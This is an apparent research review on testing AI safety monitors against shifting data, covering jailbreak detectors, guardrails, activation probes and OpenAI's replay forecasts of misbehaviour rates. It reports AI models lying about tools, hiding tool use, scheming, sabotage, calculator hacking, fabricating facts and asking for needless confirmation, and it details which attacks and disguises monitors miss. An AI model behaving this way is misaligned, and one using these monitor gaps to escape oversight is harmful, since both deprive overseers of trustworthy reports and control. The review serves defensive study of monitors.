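|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

From these results they derived three rules for a fair test:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
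- Within each test period, the harmless and malicious apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by the Android functions they call.
- The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android.

Breaking the third rule can hide the decay completely. A MaMaDroid classifier trained mostly on malware had an F1 score of 0.30 on later apps when 10% of them were malicious and 0.96 when 90% were. It caught the same share of malware both times, but precision rises with the base rate, and F1 rises with precision. For AI monitors, harm is so rare that following the rule literally would take an enormous test set, so it is easier to recalculate precision for the real base rate, but no similar recalculation can replace following the two rules about dates.

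To summarise the decay in one number, Pendlebury and colleagues average the monthly scores over the test period:

$$\text{average} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_{N-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}s_N}{N-1}$$

Here s₁ is the score in the first month, s₂ the score in the second and so on, and N is the number of months. The first and last months count half. Over 24 months, the average F1 was 0.32 for MaMaDroid, 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.64 for a third classifier, a neural network. Going by the published results, MaMaDroid would have looked best, with an F1 of up to 0.99 on data that were 86% malware. DREBIN did better than the neural network for the first few months, so a team that retrains often might still prefer DREBIN.

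The labels limit what such a test can measure. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they left out the 13% or so in between. Antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, which is one reason their data stop in 2016. For AI monitors, too, the newest attacks are likely to have the least reliable labels, so a temporal split usually measures a change that is some way in the past, and measures it on the clearer cases.

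The result also depends on the date at which the tester splits the data. *AndroTruth* (2025), a dataset for sorting malware into families, shows large drops in performance when the data is split by year. One of its two models had an accuracy of 11.5% with a split at 2020 and 29.9% with a split at 2022. The later split leaves more data to train on and a shorter future period to predict, and the comparison doesn't separate these two effects. The extended version of the original study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

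Repeating this work for AI monitors requires dated attacks, which are scarce. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that most security benchmarks lack usable dates, and that a single snapshot cannot show drift however it is split. Leong's "temporal" condition has this problem because the test ignores the dates of its jailbreaks.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

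In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated February to December 2023. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to detect jailbreaks using the first month of data, then tested it on the other nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They then tried to keep the detector up to date without new human labels. Each week, the current detector labelled that week's prompts, and they trained a new detector on everything collected so far, treating those labels as correct. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks. Weekly retraining raised this to 99.7%, whether it used the detector's own labels or the true ones.

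Self-labelling depends on having enough initial training data. When that data covered one week instead of a month, and the false positive rate was 0.3%, weekly self-labelling caught 97.3% of jailbreaks. Monthly self-labelling caught 95.6%, barely more than the 95.5% caught by a detector that was never retrained. Retraining on true labels still caught 99.8%. Self-labelling also did little for smaller models, and one in which only the detector's final layer was retrained got slightly worse.

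Part of this timeline is simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from just 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. Archived copies of the site show how the votes changed, but not who used which template on which day. Piet and colleagues therefore drew ten jailbreaks for each day from a model of two kinds of user. Novices choose each template in proportion to its votes, and experienced users in proportion to how fast its votes are growing. Each template enters the stream on the day its votes peaked, and each copy contains a harmful request from a separate collection. About 900 more jailbreaks come from dated posts on forums and prompt-sharing sites. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and date from the same months.

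The pace of change comes largely from the sampling model. With 3,000 draws from 76 templates, each template appears about 40 times on average, and a popular one can stay in the stream for months. This favours self-labelling, because most of one week's jailbreaks resemble those of the week before. Real attackers may well change their jailbreaks faster, and they notice when one stops working. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector, and their simulated users keep sending jailbreaks that it already blocks.

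A false positive rate of 0.1% means flagging about 20 of the 19,650 harmless prompts, and only about two in a single month. The fixed detector caught 94.5% of jailbreaks in the last month at that rate, but one or two unusual harmless prompts could have moved the threshold and changed the figure. It seems safe to conclude that a fixed detector gets worse, but the speed of the decline and the success of self-labelling are much less certain to carry over to a real service.

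### Newer tests with dates

A newer test uses threats from the live traffic of a commercial product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that monitors the content of requests and replies. The security company Sangfor put it into production on 30 March 2026. Over the next three months, 15 new threats got past it or its successors. The team built test sets for six of these threats, mostly from real traffic, and retrained the guardrail after each one. This amounts to six successive temporal splits. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

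| New threat, in order of retraining | Original guardrail | Version just before retraining on it | Version just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

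The original guardrail scored between 77 and 94 on six public benchmarks, and the later versions scored about the same, so the benchmarks did not reveal these gaps. Training on earlier threats raised the score on the next one by only 3 to 11 points. The threats also differed so much that a tester who used the first to predict the score on the second would have expected about 73 and found 25. A temporal split measures one past change, and here changes a few weeks apart produced very different scores.

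These scores don't measure the guardrail's performance on ordinary traffic, because the team chose threats that had already got past it. Selection can't fully explain the low scores, though. None of the eight open-source guardrails in the comparison scored above 27.1 on misinformation about territory, and the team hadn't chosen the threats for getting past those. Those guardrails may have scored low because their developers had a different policy and never meant them to block such content. In that case, part of the shift is in what counts as harmful rather than in what users do.

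F1 also does not show whether a guardrail mostly misses harmful prompts or wrongly flags harmless ones. On role-play prompts, the original guardrail scored a respectable 84.1 and caught 97% of the harmful ones, but it wrongly flagged 67% of the harmless ones. On gambling prompts, it caught only 43% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones.

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines several drift monitors with retraining and tests them on Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments. The test compares a single batch of 6,500 comments from 2017 with a sample of earlier ones. Although the comments are dated, they don't form a chronological stream, so the test has no point at which the shift begins and can't measure detection delay.

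Of the seven quantities the system tracks, three crossed their thresholds: the rate of attacks on people's identity, the average severity of those attacks, and the share of comments that were toxic but missed. All three depend on human annotations or true labels. The other four, which need no labels, stayed below their thresholds. They were the change in wording, the classifier's uncertainty, its average toxicity score, and the share of comments it classified as toxic. In live use, where labels come late or never, this system might not have detected the change.

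The change was also mild. The classifier caught 84.5% of toxic comments from 2017, and its threshold had been set to catch at least 85% of earlier ones. The sampling removed any change there might have been over time in the share of comments that were toxic. Missed toxic comments made up 7.7% of the batch and 15.5% of its toxic comments, so about half the batch must have been toxic, far more than on a normal comment page.

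Xin and colleagues also report that retraining on selected difficult comments worked better than retraining on a random balanced sample, with 87.8% of toxic comments caught against 85.0%. This comparison is hard to rely on because, by the same arithmetic, the figures for the random sample imply a test batch that was only a third toxic, although both versions were supposed to be tested on the same comments.

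### Withholding a whole source

Changing the dataset can matter much more than changing the year. When Xin and colleagues trained the classifier on one collection of toxic comments and tested it on DynaHate, which people wrote to fool classifiers, it caught only 71% of the toxic comments. This time the classifier's uncertainty and scores also crossed their thresholds.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared random splits with held-out datasets, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts with 105,000 items in all. The monitors were probes on the activations of four language models. For the held-out test, Fomin trained each probe on all datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every dataset. Fomin measured AUC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. For one Llama model, AUC was 0.996 with a random split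 and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. Across the four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The likely cause is a shortcut in which the probe recognises the dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset is often enough to classify a prompt correctly. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the model's activations with 96.6% accuracy. The shortcut isn't limited to these one-sided datasets, since a gap of 12.5 points remained on five that mix attacks with harmless prompts. Standard remedies such as reweighting the data did not close this gap.

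Splitting data by date does not stop a detector from learning to recognize where the data came from. In Piet and colleagues' timeline, the jailbreaks and the harmless prompts cover the same months, as the malware rules require, but they come from different websites, so the detector may have partly learned to tell JailbreakChat from WildChat. Withholding an attack type does not prevent this either if other items from the same dataset stay in the training data, because the format and style remain familiar.

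In a small test, Piet and colleagues used two programs, GCG and AutoDAN, to generate jailbreaks unlike any in their timeline. The weekly self-labelling detector, which had caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks in the timeline, caught only 14% of the successful GCG prompts and 10% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. A different monitor caught 79% of the GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN prompts. It looks for prompts that drew a harmful reply, replaces the harmful request in each with ten others, and checks whether the model answers those too. This method depends on what a jailbreak does rather than how it looks, but it performed worse than the detector on the timeline.

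### Seven unfamiliar failures

Developers train commercial monitors on so much data that it is hard to find a kind of failure the data doesn't include. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) solved this by training their own monitors on a deliberately narrow set of about 85,000 conversations and testing them on seven kinds of failure excluded from that set. When they used a language model to search the training conversations for these failures, it usually flagged less than 1% of the conversations, and most of those were false positives.

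The basic monitor is a guard model, a language model trained to separate safe from unsafe conversations. Feng and colleagues combined it with out-of-distribution detectors, which measure how unusual a conversation is, not how harmful. One uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the text. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance between the conversation's activations h and those of safe training conversations, which have mean μ and covariance Σ:

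$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

The combined score is the guard model's score plus a multiple of the detector's. To avoid tuning on the unfamiliar failures, the researchers chose the largest multiple that did not reduce the share of familiar harm caught. Every threshold allowed a 1% false positive rate on familiar harmless conversations. The table shows the percentage of harmful conversations caught by monitors that use a 9-billion-parameter model.

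| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
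| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 38.8% for the guard model alone and 45.7% with both detectors, but those include the familiar harm. Adding the detectors improves the average by about the same amount with or without that harm. An out-of-distribution detector can do badly by itself, as when a model that rated its own certainty about each conversation caught 7.1% of the conversations involving the seven unfamiliar kinds of harm.

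The results vary more than the average shows. The guard model flagged insecure code and lies about tools less often than it flagged ordinary harmless conversations, so raising alarms at random would have caught more. In the case of the lies, the tool calls in the training data always succeeded and counted as safe, so the guard model apparently learned that tool calls are safe. Perplexity didn't help because it is averaged over the whole conversation, so a few strange words hardly change it.

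The main weakness of a split by kind is that the result depends largely on which kinds someone chooses to withhold. Without the conversations in which the model tries to control the user, the guard model's average would fall from 31.3% to 22.8%. A developer can't use either number to predict how many unforeseen failures a monitor will catch, because nobody knows which of the seven kinds the next failure will resemble. The test does show that a monitor can score 91% on familiar harm and almost nothing on an unfamiliar kind.

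Unfamiliar data can be a problem even when it is harmless. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, which the training set did not cover. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the distance detector it flagged 98.4%. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut this to 7.6% without reducing the share of harm caught. This fix needs few examples, but the team has to notice the change first. If a real service gained users in a new language, reviewers would have to deal with many false flags until then.

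Feng and colleagues tested whether more varied training data helps guard models catch kinds of failure they weren't trained on. They trained models on six of the seven kinds and tested them on the seventh. For comparison, they counted the failures caught by at least one of six separate models, each trained on one additional kind. Training on all six together was much better for scheming and hidden tool use but made little difference for most other kinds.

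A tester can also withhold one kind of data from training and inject it later, so that the data is unfamiliar to the monitor and the tester knows when the shift begins. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) excludes a category of harm from a probe's initial training, then adds it to recorded traffic on a fixed schedule. The study lists drift in live deployment as untested.

### Long inputs and disguised attacks

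When Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect cyber misuse of Gemini, they left out long prompts because including them made training 22 times as expensive. They also held out publicly listed jailbreaks and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. They trained on multi-turn conversations but did not use them to set the threshold.

The table gives error rates in percent for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged the prompts from written instructions. The simple probe averages a score over all the words in a prompt. The attention probe learns which words to give more weight. The selected probe, which the team used for further experiments, applies such weights within windows of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the highest window score.

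| Test set | In probe training? | Simple probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Innocent security questions | Yes | 11.4 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Innocent multi-turn chats on security | Yes | 8.2 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| Ordinary long prompts | No | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
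| **Miss rate** | | | | | |
| Short attacks | Yes | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Long attacks | No | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Public jailbreaks | No | 70.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | No | 47.6 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The simple probe missed nearly all long attacks because it averages scores across the whole prompt. A harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes about 0.01% of the average. Taking the highest score instead can cause false alarms, presumably because a longer text has more chances of producing a stray high score. One probe of this type missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.3% of long attacks, and the selected probe came fairly close to that rate without being trained on long prompts.

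Whether a kind of data was in training is a poor predictor of how hard it was for the probe. The selected probe missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, which it had trained on, but only 2.4% of public jailbreaks, which it hadn't. It also missed a smaller share of public jailbreaks than of plain short attacks, perhaps because the jailbreak text itself looks suspicious. A developer who tested only on kinds of data withheld from training would have overlooked one of the probe's largest weaknesses.

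In the final test on long attacks, length was already a known problem, because Kramár and colleagues had designed the new probes specifically to cope with long prompts. The long prompts were also artificial. The team surrounded short requests with publicly available code until the prompts were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The selected probe's 3.0% is good evidence that it can find a request in a mass of code. It is weaker evidence that the probe can detect a harmful purpose that emerges gradually over a long working session, and the multi-turn results give some reason to doubt that it can.

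Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The rates for innocent multi-turn chats are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests a set of 61 conversations. If so, the difference between 3.3% and 11.5% is five conversations.

### Text the monitored model did not write

Training data often lacks harmful text that the monitored model produced itself. Developers call text on-policy if the monitored model produced it, and off-policy if it came from a person, another model or a script. This distinction matters little for a monitor of users' prompts, which the model never writes. It could matter a lot for a probe meant to detect lying, because a model's activations may differ between processing someone else's lie and producing its own.

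On-policy lies are hard to collect because models not trained to deceive seldom do so when asked an ordinary question. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes one workaround. The researchers added an instruction to deceive while the model wrote its reply, then removed it before another model judged the reply. The model wrote the deceptive replies itself, but only 27% to 29% of them came without the instruction. Deceptive replies were also shorter on average than truthful ones, so a probe could learn to detect length instead of deception.

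McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise exchanges that might lead to serious harm. The probes had an average AUC above 0.91 on several real-world datasets and performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors. This doesn't show that training on synthetic text would also work for detecting deception, because a lie may leave no trace in the text, while the stakes of a conversation are usually visible whether the text is synthetic or real.

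The evidence here is mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) notes that different forms of deception may be represented differently inside a model, which would explain why probes trained on one form fail on another. Its probes, trained on a much wider range of falsehoods, worked well on models that lie about a hidden goal, where an earlier study had found probes ineffective. This result favours variety in the training data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the text.

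The same question arises when developers test a monitor instead of training one. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, OpenAI and Anthropic use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain a harmful action, to test the monitors that review their internal agents. A monitor that catches these may still miss sabotage that an agent plans and words itself. To measure the difference, a tester would have to compare the monitor's miss rates on the same harmful actions in constructed transcripts and in the agent's own, with the task, length and outcome held constant.

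## Replaying real conversations

Constructed transcripts may contain text that the monitored model would never write. Replay avoids this problem by having the new model continue conversations that real users began. Williams and colleagues used replay to forecast how often new versions of ChatGPT would misbehave, then measured how often they did in deployment. The comparison is unusually direct evidence of how closely a simulated deployment matches a real one.

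### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in an environment as close to production as possible.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
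4. Fix the grading instructions for every category of misbehaviour, and have a language model label each reply with them. The share of replies it labels as misbehaviour is the forecast, which the team then freezes.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real traffic and compare the rates.

The method developed from OpenAI's December 2025 production evaluations, which supplied most of the categories of misaligned behaviour. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company's earlier research could predict whether a rate would rise very significantly, a more modest aim than forecasting the rate itself.

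Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, of which eleven were kinds of unacceptable content, such as harassment and extremism, and most of the rest were kinds of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking was the grader. The sample excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

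Each replay stops after one reply, so it cannot show how the user would have reacted or how the conversation would have continued. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

To score a forecast, the study uses a multiplicative error. If the forecast rate is $\hat{r}$ and the rate observed after release is $r$, the error is

$$\max\left(\frac{\hat{r}}{r}, \frac{r}{\hat{r}}\right)$$

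The error is the larger of the forecast and true rates divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast scores 1. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. A ratio suits rare behaviours because a forecast of 1 per 100,000 is badly wrong when the true rate is 20 per 100,000, even though the two rates differ by only 0.019 percentage points.

### What the forecasts got right

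OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 across all releases. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than that and some were much worse. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
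| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The most impressive forecast is the one for lying about tools. The rate tripled from one model to the next, and the replay predicted this almost exactly.

Over 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from model to model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both methods.

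Predicting the direction of a change is a better test, since repeating the old rate predicts no change. Replay was compared with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing tests built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover nine kinds of unacceptable content, which gives 27 changes over three releases. In 13 of the 27, the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the right direction in 12 of these and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so the failure rate stayed at zero and predicted no change.

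Only four of the 13 changes involve GPT-5.4, the one release for which the team made its forecasts without knowing the outcome. Replay got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two.

A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change a lot, so selecting cases by predicted change is also useful. Replay predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the same 27 cases, and the rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of them. The predicted size of the change was less reliable. Replay predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce unsafe replies about self-harm less than a fifth as often as its predecessor, but the observed rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0.

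These predictions of direction compare replays of the new and old models, so errors that affect both mostly cancel. For harassment, for example, replay gave rates of 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, when the observed rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Both estimates were far too low, but the conclusion that little would change was about right.

### No overall gain over the old rates

Before GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that replay would forecast its rates better than assuming that nothing would change. The result did not support this. Replay was better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that 66% of the possible random swaps of the two forecasts within categories would favour replay at least as much as the real result did.

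A second hypothesis compared replay with rates estimated from Challenging Prompts. The team obtained these by fitting a line, in each category, to the results of only three earlier models. The figures for both hypotheses changed as the team revised its forecasts and corrected errors:

| Version of the analysis | Better than old rates | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
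| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before the team saw the outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The headline forecasts come from the April version, which used a more realistic replay. The team made them without seeing the outcomes, but not before the release. After looking at the outcomes, the team found a programming error that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than they were. It also found that someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Each correction made replay look worse, which is a reason to trust the team's honesty. Still, Williams and colleagues rightly say that the final p-value of 0.047 no longer counts as confirmation.

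The comparison with the old rates depends on one category, fabricated facts. The registered score gives most weight to common behaviours, and without this category the total would have favoured replay. The category's labels are also doubtful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the grader for fabricated facts has relatively low precision, and the GPT-5.5 card suggests that removing personal details from conversations causes false positives. The result therefore leaves replay's rate forecasts unsupported, but does not show that they are useless.

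Replay had a smaller error than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 categories with smaller changes. Williams and colleagues emphasise the first result, but selecting categories with large changes favours replay, because assuming no change guarantees an error of at least a factor of 1.5 in each of them.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the team observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. The problem had tripled, although the forecast implied it would nearly disappear.

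Calculator hacking is also the method's main success in finding new problems. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search found it when the team later replayed that release. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations, and the search of real traffic found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and almost certainly at least ten times. The prediction therefore depends on the search never missing a behaviour that appears ten times, and finding one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence for that.

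### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the old conversations differ from the new ones or because the replay environment differs from production. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 twice, once on conversations with GPT-5.2 and once on conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. The forecast's ratio to the observed rate is then a product:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{observed}} = \frac{\text{replay on old conversations}}{\text{replay on new conversations}} \times \frac{\text{replay on new conversations}}{\text{observed}}$$

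The first factor on the right measures the effect of using older conversations. The second measures the effect of the environment, because it compares replay and production for the same model on the same kind of conversation. The two factors can offset each other. For example, if one is 2 and the other is 0.5, their product is 1.

Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay environment and production. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the differences alone must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated the replies differently from the production system. They have since changed that software. Behaviour that depends on a browser or other tools is also harder to replay than plain conversation, because someone has to simulate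 what the tools return.

OpenAI considers this good news because engineers can fix a replay environment but can't know what users will ask next month. That seems reasonable for releases a few months apart. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar models with similar uses, so relying on older conversations may matter more for a model with an important new ability. If a new version were the first that could control a user's computer, for example, few old conversations would contain requests to do so.

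Later replays of GPT-5.5 on its own conversations had a median environment error of 1.2 for unacceptable content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, according to the GPT-5.6 card. Chance explains most of the errors for unacceptable content but not several of those for misaligned behaviour. The team could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay software too much. Improving a simulation can therefore prevent a team from checking its earlier forecasts, unless it keeps the old version running long enough to score them.

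The GPT-5.6 card mainly reports the difference between two replays, which is the more reliable use of the method. For example, it predicts that rule-breaking sexual content will rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. The card calls a change significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 10% of the time, and it does not correct for the number of categories. With 20 categories, about two would pass this test even if nothing had changed.

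The rates also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for the earlier models and found that the median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions that OpenAI gives the model) may explain part of the variation within a deployment. A forecast can therefore be wrong partly because the two weeks used to check it were unusual. The team had sampled conversations from a long period to even out this variation, but concluded afterwards that the most recent ones might have worked better.

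### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, the public collection that Piet and colleagues used for their harmless prompts. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for letting the collectors publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The mean error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

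An average error of 2.44 is small for conversations that were two or three years old, but individual forecasts could be much further off. A companion study with five models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.65.

WildChat did worst on behaviour involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in its conversations. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with agents. A few extreme ratios probably explain that number, since the average error over all eight categories of misaligned behaviour was 3.6. Even so, WildChat revealed GPT-5.1's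 calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, so a new model can fail in a conversation that did not already contain a failure.

External researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, and several categories depend on it. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to judge whether the model knew it was unsure.

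WildChat was somewhat more useful for ranking models than for predicting rates. When Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but far from dependable. Overall rankings matched those from another test much more closely. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. They compared the resulting ranking of 11 of these models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 out of 55 pairs.

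Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether WildChat reveals a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high, or whether both methods mostly measure ordinary quality, such as how well a model follows instructions. If they mostly measure ordinary quality, their agreement is no evidence that ordinary conversations can predict rare, serious failures.

### The same grader on both sides

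An accurate forecast of a model's behaviour doesn't show that the grader is accurate. Williams and colleagues use the same grader before and after release, so their comparison doesn't reveal any mistake it makes both times.

Suppose a new model fabricates facts in 100 of every 100,000 replies. The grader catches 20 of these and wrongly flags 30 honest replies, so it reports a rate of 50 per 100,000. If the replay is realistic, the grader reports the same rate there, and the forecast has a multiplicative error of 1, which is perfect. Yet the grader misses 80% of the fabrications, and 60% of its flags are wrong. The forecast could be perfect even if the grader missed every fabrication and flagged only honest replies.

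This doesn't matter much to a developer who only wants to know whether the new model will cause more flags than the old one, but a developer who wants to use the grader as a safety monitor needs to know its miss rate and false positive rate. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had already validated for other purposes, but their forecasts add no evidence about either rate.

Replay could still provide good material for testing a monitor. The requests are real, and the new model writes its own replies, so a probe that uses the model's activations can run on them too. But replay doesn't provide an independent judgement of each reply. In practice, that means people have to label the replies, including some unflagged ones, without having seen the monitor's decisions.

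Using a second monitor to choose which replies people read can save much of the effort that random sampling would waste, as earlier examples showed. Suppose a monitor leaves a million replies unflagged, and a second monitor finds 10,000 of them suspicious. Reviewers read 1,000 of the suspicious replies and 1,000 of the other 990,000. Each harmful reply they find in the suspicious group represents 10, and each one they find in the larger group represents 990. If they find five in the suspicious group and none in the larger one, the best estimate is that the first monitor missed 50 harmful replies. But finding none in 1,000 is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, so the larger group could still contain almost 3,000. The second monitor reduces the reading needed to find misses that it can recognise, but harmful replies that both monitors miss take as much reading to find as before.

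The number of harmful replies also limits the test. A replay of 200,000 conversations would contain about 70 cases of calculator hacking at the observed rate of 35.2 per 100,000, enough for a rough estimate of the miss rate. It would contain only about nine cases of extremism, at the observed rate of 4.6 per 100,000.

OpenAI has used human labels to test, on a small scale, a monitor that checks the work of its internal coding agents. The monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means something a user would strongly object to. The GPT-5.5 card reports that people labelled 21 real transcripts as level 3, and that the monitor rated these 3 or higher 97.6% of the time over ten runs on each. On 63 borderline transcripts, it did so only 69% of the time. It caught 100% and 99.1% on two sabotage test sets, so those tests alone would not have warned a developer about the borderline cases.

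With only 21 transcripts, even a monitor that caught every case could have a miss rate of up to 13%, assuming the cases were drawn at random. If reviewers found the transcripts using an earlier version of the monitor, the true miss rate could be higher still, because they would not have seen the cases that version missed.

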